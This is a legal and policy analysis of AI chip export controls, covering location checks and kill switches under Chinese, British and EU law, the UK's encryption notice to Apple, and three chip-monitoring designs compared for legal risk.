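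Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", but this did not directly answer the question about location. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. It distinguished these controls from phone-finding features and monitoring software, which customers knowingly choose to use, though Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence requirement weakened that distinction.

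### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese officials discouraged sales without a formal finding. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by mid-August 2025 they had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work. In September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

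The pattern continued with the more powerful H200. BIS began considering licenses for it in January 2026, and Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Chinese officials withheld permission for large-scale imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why.

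It is unclear how much the fear of tracking contributed to the import restrictions. Reuters attributes them to China's wish to depend less on American technology, and security may have been a convenient reason to give. Either way, a chipmaker could satisfy every written rule in China and still be unable to sell there.

### Selling a chip with a mechanism inside

Under the Cybersecurity Law, suppliers of network products may not install malicious programs. They must fix security flaws promptly and report them to users and officials. If a product collects information about its users, the supplier must tell them and get their consent.

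The law doesn't define a malicious program. A location check that the seller explained and the buyer accepted would not ordinarily count as one, though the CAC might disagree. A command that let BIS stop a chip against its owner's wishes would be much easier to call malicious. Another provision forbids interfering with the normal operation of someone else's network, and Chinese criminal law punishes serious damage to computer systems with prison. An engineer who disabled chips in Shanghai on BIS's orders could therefore be committing a crime in China.

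Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026, made it easier to punish foreigners whose conduct abroad endangers the country's cybersecurity. They also raised the maximum fine from 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia, to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The new maximum applies to violations with the worst consequences, such as a power grid's control system losing its main functions.

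A failed security review would cost Nvidia far more than these fines. Chinese operators of critical systems, such as those in energy, finance and government, may need a review before they buy equipment that could affect national security. In May 2023, the CAC announced that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed one. According to Geopolitechs, some operators had to remove Micron's chips, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. An operator that uses a product after it fails a review can be fined one to ten times the purchase price. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that would be $300 million to $3 billion.

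| Chinese law | What it forbids | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Supplying a network product with a malicious program | Usually up to 500,000 yuan, but up to 10 million for the worst harm |
| Cybersecurity Law | Using a product in a critical system after it fails a required security review | One to ten times the purchase price |
| Data Security Law | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | Up to 5 million yuan and possible closure of the business |
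| Data Security Law | Sending "important data" abroad without following the export rules | Up to 10 million yuan and possible closure of the business |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Carrying out discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens or organizations | Lawsuits for damages |
| Decree 835 | Carrying out or assisting "improper" foreign measures | Asset freezes, bans on trade and data transfers, and possible criminal liability |

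### Sending the chip's reports abroad

The Data Security Law conflicts more directly with a reporting duty. BIS has agents who investigate crimes, so it probably counts as foreign law enforcement, and a company in China would need approval before giving it data stored in China. The utilization records in a data center's servers would clearly qualify. A reply to a location check is less clear, because the chip creates it when the check arrives. Nvidia could argue that the reply was never "stored" in China, though a Chinese official could easily reject such a technical reading. Sending the data through Nvidia might not help either, if everyone knew that BIS would receive it.

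China's general rules on exporting data are less of an obstacle. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Since 2024, this requirement has applied only if officials have told the company, or announced publicly, that its data is important. The location of one commercial chip would probably not qualify, but a list of every large AI data center in China might. A usage meter that identified individual customers could also fall under the separate rules on personal information.

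### The laws against foreign measures

China's counter-sanctions laws would apply because of where the demand came from, even if the data was harmless. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, a Chinese company can sue anyone who harms it by carrying out a discriminatory foreign restriction. Several Chinese courts accepted such lawsuits in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026). A buyer whose chips stopped working because of a BIS order would have a plausible claim.

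The Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules fit chips less well. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* describes them as covering foreign laws that restrict Chinese companies' trade with third countries. An American condition on an American company's sale to China is different. The ministry issued its first prohibition under the rules on May 2, 2026, forbidding compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also bound foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries.

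Decree 835, which China's cabinet published in April 2026, has no such limit. Under Xinhua's text, *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the Justice Ministry and other agencies decide whether a foreign measure is "improper". They consider international law, the harm to China or its companies, and whether the regulated conduct is appropriately connected to the foreign country. If they find the measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organizations can apply for an exemption, but the decree doesn't offer one to foreign companies.

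The penalties could be severe for a company with a large Chinese business. 郑, 应 and colleagues (2026) explain in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, a note for the law firm Han Kun, that the decree can apply to people and organizations outside China. If a foreign company promotes or takes part in an improper measure, officials can put it on a list of malicious entities, freeze its Chinese assets, and stop people in China from trading with it or sending it data.

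China first used Decree 835 after European Union officials sought information held in China while investigating whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment, had received unfair subsidies. On May 15, 2026, China's Justice Ministry declared the cross-border investigation improper and prohibited everyone from assisting it, according to the announcement in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. Morrison Foerster reports that Chinese officials objected to the demands as extensive and unnecessary. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* reports that in August the ministry made a similar finding about another EU subsidy investigation.

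A monthly report on a chip's location would be a much narrower demand. The buyer would also have agreed to it in advance, whereas Nuctech was resisting an investigation. But the decree protects China's interests as well as the company's, so the Justice Ministry could object even if the buyer did not.

A companion regulation, Decree 834, could affect audits because it restricts foreign efforts to gather information about Chinese supply chains, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). An auditor who counted chips in one data center might avoid trouble, but one who asked where other Chinese companies got their chips would take a greater risk.

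### One chip under two laws

The Chip Security Act would directly create little conflict over a chip lawfully in China, because nobody has diverted it. A license condition is more likely than the Act to require continuing reports. For example, BIS might let Nvidia sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai on condition that Nvidia report each month where every chip is.

1. A chip in Shanghai replies to a server in Seoul. Sending this message is probably lawful under China's data export rules.
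2. Nvidia includes the result in its report to BIS. If the reply counts as data stored in China, someone may need Chinese approval first.
3. The Justice Ministry declares the license condition improper. The buyer must now stop the replies or get an exemption.
4. The replies stop, but the license still requires Nvidia to report.

If Nvidia did not report, BIS could seek a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $600 million for 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. If Nvidia did report, the largest fine under China's Data Security Law would be 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. Judged by fines alone, Nvidia would do better to obey BIS, but it could lose the whole Chinese market under Decree 835. The Shanghai company would have a stronger reason to obey Chinese law, because its staff and most of its property would be in China.

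The two governments could prevent the conflict by agreeing on how to check the chips. BIS's inspection visits in China have relied on a 2004 arrangement with China's Commerce Ministry. A similar agreement could cover a count of the chips or a monthly location check. Without an agreement, BIS would probably refuse further licenses, or China would refuse the imports.

### Chinese law as a defense in American courts

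If BIS penalized Nvidia, a US court might treat the Chinese ban as a reason for leniency but would be less likely to excuse the violation. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property the US government had seized in wartime. It failed to produce all the bank records the trial court had ordered, because Swiss law made disclosing them a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the order but ruled that the judge should not have dismissed the case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply.

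In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court said that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove an American judge's power to order it. Judges should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it is available another way, and each country's interests.

Chinese companies have already lost under this approach in a national security case. *In re Sealed Case* (2019) involved three Chinese banks that resisted subpoenas for records about a company suspected of helping North Korea evade sanctions. The banks argued that Chinese law required the request to go through China's government. The D.C. Circuit upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each bank, partly because earlier requests through official channels had produced little. BIS could make a similar argument about chip records.

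A duty under foreign law can defeat a claim in an American court. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices, and China's Commerce Ministry told the court that Chinese law had required it. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that judges should respect such a statement but need not accept it. An appeals court then reviewed the Chinese rules itself, found that they had required the price-fixing, and ordered the case dismissed in 2021.

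That result would help Nvidia only a little. The vitamin makers were Chinese companies acting under Chinese law, and private buyers sued them. Nvidia is an American company that would have accepted a license condition, and its opponent would be the US government. Nvidia could also have avoided the conflict by not selling to China. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), company executives accused of violating the US embargo on Cuba cited British and Canadian laws against complying with it. A federal trial court rejected that defense on similar grounds, because those laws had not forced the executives to trade with Cuba.

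An exporter would probably do better to tell BIS about the Chinese ban early and ask for a different condition. The Shanghai company might need a defense less, since an American court may have no jurisdiction over it.

### When someone smuggled the chip

The H20 inquiry concerned chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China, not smuggled ones. US export rules forbid anyone to buy, store, use or resell a chip that they know was exported in violation of those rules. A Chinese company that knowingly holds smuggled chips is breaking US law whether or not the chips report their location, so it could not blame the violation on a Chinese ban on such reporting.

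Chinese law would also have less effect on the evidence. If BIS had authorized a chip for Malaysia and the chip stopped responding to a nearby server, Nvidia could report this using records kept outside China. But someone in Shenzhen might still need Chinese approval to send BIS the chip's serial number.

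## Britain's order to Apple and European limits on built-in access

In January 2025, Britain's Home Secretary secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to decrypt data that customers store on iCloud. Apple stopped offering a security feature in Britain, and the US government objected to this foreign order about an American product. The case is still before a tribunal. British ministers had a law written for this purpose, while the FBI had none in its 2016 dispute with Apple. But European human rights law limits such orders, and EU statutes would also restrict a US monitoring mechanism on chips in the EU.

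### What a British notice can demand

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to build and maintain the ability to help with surveillance. Keenan and Basri (2026), two lawyers at University College London, explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice does not authorize any surveillance. Officials still need a warrant or similar authority to carry it out, as they do under CALEA. Unlike CALEA, which gives law enforcement no power over the design of equipment, a British notice can require a redesign, even by a company abroad.

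*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list what a notice may include. An operator may have to:

- begin handing over intercepted messages within one working day of receiving a warrant
- be able to intercept up to 1 in 10,000 of its British users at once, or 3,000 people for a service with 30 million
- install equipment that the government supplies for collecting data about communications
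- help officials get data out of a device by interfering with it
- remove encryption that the operator applied, where "reasonably practicable"
- tell the government about planned changes to its services

Part 9 of the Act also sets safeguards. The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider the notice's benefits, cost and technical feasibility. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice as necessary and proportionate. The government must pay something toward the company's costs. The notice normally expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it.

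A company that objects can send the notice back for review. During the review, it need not comply with the disputed part, but it may not change its services in a way that would make surveillance harder. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

A notice probably could not require routine location checks on AI chips. Its purpose must be to help with warrants and other authorizations under the Act, and those are for surveillance, not for enforcing export licenses. A notice might require a cloud company to keep the ability to extract usage records from its chips under a warrant. The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to cover many cloud companies, but a chipmaker that only sells hardware would be harder to include. Requiring remote disablement would be harder still to justify, since the warrants are for obtaining information.

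### Apple's withdrawal and the American reaction

The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the decryption keys only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if it receives a warrant. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the January 2025 notice covered Apple's users worldwide.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users in February 2025. It lists ten kinds of data that lost the option of this protection, including photos, notes and device backups. Another 15 kinds, such as health data, kept it by default, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Apple could not turn the setting off for people who already used it, so it said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts. Apple had apparently set no deadline for this by late November 2026, according to *UK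 secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

President Trump called the British order "something that you hear about with China". Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, worried that it threatened Americans' privacy and ordered a legal review. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* that Britain then issued a new notice covering only British users. The Financial Times quoted British officials as saying that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it.

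Britain could settle the diplomatic dispute by exempting Americans from its order to Apple. The United States could not easily exempt Europeans from checks on exported chips, because the purpose of the Chip Security Act is to check chips in other countries.

### The tribunal case

Apple challenged the first notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in Singh and Johnson's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). In October 2025, it dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, presumably meaning the new notice. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) is also pursuing a claim with Privacy International and two individuals.

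On November 19, 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled on whether the government could keep refusing to confirm the notice. The Home Secretary argued that confirmation would harm national security. British judges usually accept such assessments, but the tribunal inferred that the government had authorized officials to brief newspapers about the notice. The government had also let Apple brief senior members of the Trump administration. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, reports the tribunal's view that anyone with even a passing interest already knew about the notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government had produced no assessment showing that the 2025 disclosures caused harm.

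The tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice but did not publish its contents. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with users' rights more than its purpose requires. A government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) replied that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

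### Podchasov v. Russia

Apple's argument about users' rights depends on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Britain and every EU member. The European Court of Human Rights enforces the treaty, and the court's most relevant decision is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024).

In 2017, Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt messages linked to six phone numbers, which it said belonged to suspected terrorists. Telegram replied that it could not decrypt its "secret chats" without weakening encryption for all users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that the law behind the order violated his right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

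A government may interfere with this right if the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition includes proportionality, which means that the harm must not be excessive for what the measure achieves. The court also looks for safeguards against abuse. It accepted that Russia had a legitimate aim in fighting terrorism, but objected to three parts of the law:

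- **Storage.** Companies had to keep the content of everyone's messages for six months, and data about those messages for a year, whether or not anyone suspected the users of a crime.
- **Access.** The security services could reach the stored data directly, without showing the company a court order.
- **Decryption.** As far as the court could tell, the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages would require companies to weaken encryption for all users. It found this disproportionate, partly because experts had called for other ways to investigate suspects.

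The ruling's section on encryption rests on a technical claim that Russia did not rebut. A government could try to distinguish the case by proving that a company can decrypt one suspect's messages without exposing anyone else's. Britain can also point to the Judicial Commissioner's approval and to the spokesperson's statement that officials never have direct access to a company's systems. But Apple's British customers have lost the choice of stronger encryption whether or not they are suspects, which is close to the harm that worried the court. IRIS Merlin, a European media-law newsletter, describes the ruling as highly relevant to every country in the Convention. British judges must take the ruling into account but are not strictly bound by it.

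### Proportionality and chips

A location check would not decrypt anything, so the encryption part of *Podchasov* would not prevent it, but the rest of the ruling could still matter. The court treated Telegram's storage of messages as interference by the Russian state because Russian law required it. If a European law required Nvidia to collect location data, an owner could probably avoid the long American argument over whether Nvidia was acting for the government.

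A kill switch would be harder to defend. If one signing key could shut down every chip, anyone who stole it could threaten all the owners, most of whom had done nothing wrong. A court would probably ask whether audits or location checks could catch smugglers with less risk.

Article 8 protects companies, but less than it protects individuals. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials had demanded a copy of all the data on a server that three companies shared, which is far broader than a request for one chip's location. The European court found that the demand interfered with the companies' rights but upheld it because Norway had adequate safeguards.

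Foreign owners are in a better position under the Convention than under the US Constitution. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the court held that two men living outside Britain could complain about British agencies intercepting their communications, because the interference happened in Britain. A Malaysian company could make a similar argument if a British agency collected and examined its chip data on a server in London.

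British courts also review national security measures against foreign companies for proportionality. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear program. In *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court struck down the order because the Treasury could not justify singling out one bank for a problem that other Iranian banks shared. A rule that applied location checks to only one company's chips could face the same objection.

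### Property and privacy in the EU Charter

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7, personal data in Article 8, the freedom to run a business in Article 16 and property in Article 17. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. An owner could therefore use it against a European chip mandate but not directly against BIS. The Charter no longer applies in Britain, where the Convention protects property separately.

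Article 17 of the Charter requires fair compensation when a government takes property, and allows regulation of its use only as far as necessary for the general interest. Under Article 52, any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. American judges applying the *Penn Central* test pay most attention to how much the owner lost. European judges also ask whether a less restrictive rule would work, so even a meter that used 1 percent of a chip's capacity could be open to challenge. The remedy is also stronger in the EU, because the Court of Justice can annul an EU rule instead of ordering payment.

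In practice the Court of Justice gives governments a lot of room to restrict property rights. In *Bosphorus* (1996), Ireland had impounded an aircraft under sanctions against Yugoslavia. The Turkish company leasing it had acted in good faith and had no part in the war, but the court upheld the seizure because the aim was so important. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the court allowed Britain to order the destruction of fish on farms with a disease outbreak without compensating the owners. A government that disabled smuggled chips could cite both cases. They would be less useful for defending an order to destroy legally purchased chips that posed no particular danger, because that would look much more like taking property away.

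### When chip data is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. It does not protect companies as such. Most chips of interest to BIS are in corporate data centers, so the GDPR would not cover many of the chips' reports.

In a 2023 case about the truckmaker Scania, the Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number can be personal data for anyone who has reasonable means of linking it to a person. Applied to chips, that test gives roughly these results:

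| What the chip reports | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| Serial number and country of a chip in a company's data center | Probably not |
| The same information about a chip that a self-employed researcher owns | Probably, if the recipient can identify the researcher |
| Power and utilization readings for a whole server | Usually not |
| A log that links computing jobs to employees' accounts | Yes |

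Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence readings would mostly fall in the first and third rows, unless they came with account names or other identifying details. A usage meter that recorded who ran each job would clearly fall under the GDPR.

### Whether a US order justifies sending the data

Suppose BIS ordered a data center in Frankfurt to hand over the employee log. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, European authorities can recognize or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article leaves open other grounds for transferring the data.

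The data center would need both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending it outside the EU, according to *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board, a body of European privacy regulators. The US order does not automatically provide either one, as the law firm Hunton notes in *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*.

The data center could not rely on its legal duty to obey BIS, because the GDPR recognizes only duties under EU or national law for this purpose. It might claim a legitimate interest in avoiding US penalties, but it would have to weigh that interest against its employees' privacy. BIS could use a legal assistance treaty in a criminal smuggling case, but probably not for a routine monthly report. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales.

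Sending the data to Nvidia first would raise a different legal problem. The EU allows transfers to American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, which its General Court upheld in 2025. BIS could then ask Nvidia for the data in California. But if it was clear from the start that BIS would receive the data, a regulator could question whether the data center had any lawful reason to collect and send it.

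The simplest solution is to leave information that identifies people out of the report. BIS rarely needs to know which engineer used a chip, and a serial number with a yes or no answer would usually be enough. The EU's Data Act would still require cloud companies to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. That could protect trade secrets in a detailed usage record, but a chip's location would seldom be sensitive enough to create a conflict.

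Europe has no close equivalent of China's Decree 835. The EU's blocking law forbids European companies from obeying listed US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover chip controls. A German data center could therefore usually agree to location checks in its purchase contract.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on December 10, 2024, sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. It would cover an AI chip with a remote reporting channel, wherever the manufacturer was based. The exemption for products made exclusively for national security would not help, since these are commercial chips. The duties begin in two stages:

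- **Since September 11, 2026**, a manufacturer must warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe security incident. It must send more detail within 72 hours. This applies even to products it sold earlier.
- **From December 11, 2027**, new products must meet the full security requirements. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, leave out known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings, limit opportunities for attack and control access. It must normally provide security fixes for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

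None of this forbids a location check. A chip that responded only to one type of signed message would probably comply if the manufacturer tested it and could fix it quickly. The Act also requires manufacturers to collect only the data needed for a product's intended purpose, which would be a bigger problem for a usage meter that kept detailed records. Remote disablement would conflict with the duty to keep a product's essential functions available, unless the manufacturer could show that it had controlled the risk of a mistaken or malicious shutdown.

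The Act would probably treat a license server as part of the product if the chip needed the server to keep running and the manufacturer had designed the server's software. Tamper-resistant processors need an independent assessment, and this requirement might apply to the supervising processor in one metering proposal. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, and authorities can order a product off the market.

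A retrofit could bring an old chip under the full rules. Products sold before December 11, 2027, are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Firmware that added a remote reporting channel might well count as a substantial modification, because it would create a new way to attack the chip. The first mechanisms under the Chip Security Act could be due at almost the same time, so Nvidia would have good reason to design one version that complies with both laws.

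### No European location rule

Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have proposed its own requirement for chip location verification by early December 2026. Both control exports of some advanced technology, and their licensing authorities can attach conditions to an export license, so they could probably require a location check on a particular shipment without a new law. The EU and Britain would have less use for such checks than the United States would, since American companies design most of the chips that smugglers want and US rules already cover many of them after export.

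## Three chip designs tested against the law

The legal risk of a monitoring requirement depends mostly on what the chip reports, who receives the report and whether anyone can stop the chip. Design A reports only whether an exported chip is in its approved country. Design B sends the government a continuous record from every advanced chip, including those in American data centers. Design C stops a chip that fails to renew a license. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow Design A, but it does not direct the Commerce Department to require Design B or C.

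### Design A: one answer a day

Once a day, a server run by the exporter or a neutral body times a signed reply from each exported chip. The server's operator then tells BIS only the chip's serial number and whether the chip is in its approved country, not the measured time.

Avellar and Grunewald think the firmware and servers could be ready in about a year, and report that a rudimentary version already works on the H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The prototype makes "infeasible" hard to defend, although nobody has tested the method on millions of chips. The main benefit of new hardware would be to make the key harder to copy.

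Design A reveals very little, but it can't always tell Singapore from Malaysia. An owner in Singapore might need an audit, or BIS would have to accept either country as an answer. Design A also can't check chips that their owner has disconnected from the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues note that some AI developers want to disconnect theirs for security.

### Design B: a record every minute

Each advanced chip sends its serial number, estimated location and several usage readings to a government registry every minute. The registry also lists each chip's owner. A million chips would send 1.44 billion records a day, compared with a million yes-or-no answers under Design A.

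The readings cover arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues associate heavy traffic between chips with training or running a model on many chips at once, so the records could show when a large job started and which chips took part. They would also let a regulator check a developer's claim about how much computation it had used. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 percent of their peak speed, the total is

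10,000 × 0.4 × (989 × 10¹²) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects similar readings, but it sends them to Nvidia. Its agent also runs on the owner's server, where a dishonest owner might interfere with it. Ansari would use the counters on existing chips only for domestic rules on cooperative cloud companies. A meter that works even when the owner is uncooperative needs new hardware, such as the supervising processor described earlier. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

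### Design C: a license that runs out

Design C requires a government agency's license for every advanced chip, new or already sold, in the United States or abroad. A server does not renew the license automatically if the chip fails a location check or its owner has not filed the required paperwork.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for existing chips. The license is a small signed file that works only once, on one chip, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example of 10¹⁵ cycles would last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Petrie estimated that the firmware would take about six months to develop.

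Researchers disagree about whether existing chips are secure enough for this. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 can stop an owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the license check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes that protection as probably too weak and suggests that new chips could be necessary. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the small security blocks described earlier, which need new chips. If the government expects owners to resist, it is therefore safer to assume that new hardware will be needed.

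Design C can reveal even less than Design A. The chip only has to supply an identifier or a random number, and the owner can use a storage device to carry the license to a disconnected chip. The agency could still ask for more on the application form, such as the chip's location and purpose. The greater danger is an accidental shutdown. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection. It also recommends keeping backup copies of the signing keys in several places, because all the chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy.

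### How the designs compare

The technical papers do not rate the designs' legal risks under US law, so the ratings in the table are inferences from the cases. Only the last rating for Design C has direct support in the technical literature, since Ansari also expects many countries to object to remote disablement. "High" means the government would probably lose, have to pay or meet serious resistance abroad.

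| Question | Design A: country only | Design B: continuous record | Design C: expiring license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Low if the export needs a license, otherwise medium. ECRA allows license conditions, but *Mexican Gulf* rejected a tracker that Congress had not authorized. | High. ECRA barely covers chips that stay in the United States, and *West Virginia v. EPA* demands clear authority for major rules. | High for domestic chips, medium for exports, for the same reasons as Design B. |
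| Search or seizure | Low. *Verdugo-Urquidez* leaves most foreign owners without a claim. | High. *Patel* gives owners a chance to object before they are punished for refusing. | Medium. *Soldal* suggests that a shutdown is a seizure, but it may be a reasonable one. |
| Property | Low. Owners with small losses rarely win under *Penn Central*. | Medium. *Monsanto* may protect trade secrets in the records. | High for chips already sold. *Horne* supports payment when the government takes goods. |
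| Speech | Low. *Zauderer* allows required factual reports. | Low. A count of operations is also a fact under *Zauderer*. | Medium. *Junger* protects code but lets judges consider what it does. |
| Due process | Low. Under *Mathews*, a report alone deprives the owner of almost nothing. | Low, for the same reason. | High. *James Daniel Good* favors a hearing first when the government can afford to wait. |
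| Acceptance abroad | Medium. Europe would mostly accept it, but China could use Decree 835 against it. | High. China's Data Security Law restricts giving data to foreign law enforcement. | High. China could treat the shutdown code as a malicious program. |

BIS has tried something like Design A before. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS offered a special authorization to foreign data centers that could show their chips had not left the approved country, and named delay-based verification as one way to show this. The offer was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was repealed, so no court ruled on it. But it shows that BIS thought ECRA already allowed such a condition.

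Congress could solve one of Design B's two main problems by giving Commerce authority over domestic chips, but an American company could still object to sending the government a minute-by-minute record of its work. Design C raises fewer privacy problems than Design B, but it has more trouble with almost every other legal issue.

A high rating for property usually means only that the government must pay compensation. A high rating for authority or due process is more serious, because a court could stop the program until Congress or Commerce fixed the problem.

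### A clear statute, or an incentive

A statute that named the mechanism and the chips it covered would make the authority risk low for all three designs. It would reduce the risk from constitutional claims much less. Waiting for Congress to pass it would delay enforcement, and legislators might add limits in return for their votes. The chip industry might not oppose every such law. Nvidia said on November 30 that it supported legislation to authorize the remote-access rules.

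Commerce could also avoid a mandate by easing license requirements for chips with security features. The rebuilding.tech proposal would have changed an exemption that let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100s, or equivalent chips, a year without a license. In the riskier countries, it would have cut the limit to 200 unless the chips had certified security features. An exporter that disliked the features could still sell small numbers of chips without them or apply for a license, so it would have little to challenge in court. The exemption ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS could make the same offer through another exemption.

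This approach has a good precedent. In 2016, BIS exempted data from most export rules if the sender encrypted it to a high standard, and all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. But an incentive would still let uncertified chips leave the country. Under the 200-chip limit, a smuggler who wanted 5,000 of them would need 25 shell companies instead of three. That is more trouble, but according to the proposal, a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

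### New chips only, or payment for old ones

Applying Design C only to new chips would probably reduce its property risk from high to medium, because buyers would know about the license before they paid. However, existing chips would lack the mechanism until owners replaced them. If chips last five years and annual sales stay the same, 60 percent of the chips in use would have the mechanism after three years. If sales double every year, about 90 percent would.

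The government would lose less than those figures suggest, because a smuggler who already has older chips is unlikely to install an update that could stop them. The main loss would be coverage of lawfully held older chips that someone later diverts. Those chips might even become more valuable to smugglers because they lack the mechanism.

Paying for retrofits would bring more of the older chips under monitoring. If an update took each chip out of use for a day, compensating the owners of a million chips would cost about $16 million, based on the earlier estimate of $16 in lost value per chip per day. This is cheap, but it would cover only the installation. If the government later shut down those chips for good, it could still owe the owners their full value.

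Petrie's 2024 paper suggests two ways to encourage updates without paying. BIS could give favorable treatment on future purchases only to owners who had updated their chips, or the manufacturer could make the update a condition of the warranty. Neither would have much effect on an owner who neither wanted more chips nor needed a warranty.

### Less data in government hands

Design B would be easier to defend if companies reported one total a month instead of a reading from every chip each minute, which would probably lower the search risk from high to medium. But a company with 10,000 busy H100s would pass 10²⁵ operations in a month even if it were only answering customers' questions with a finished model. A monthly total could therefore clear a small company of training a very large model, but it could not show that a big company had trained one. The total might also arrive after the training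 run was over.

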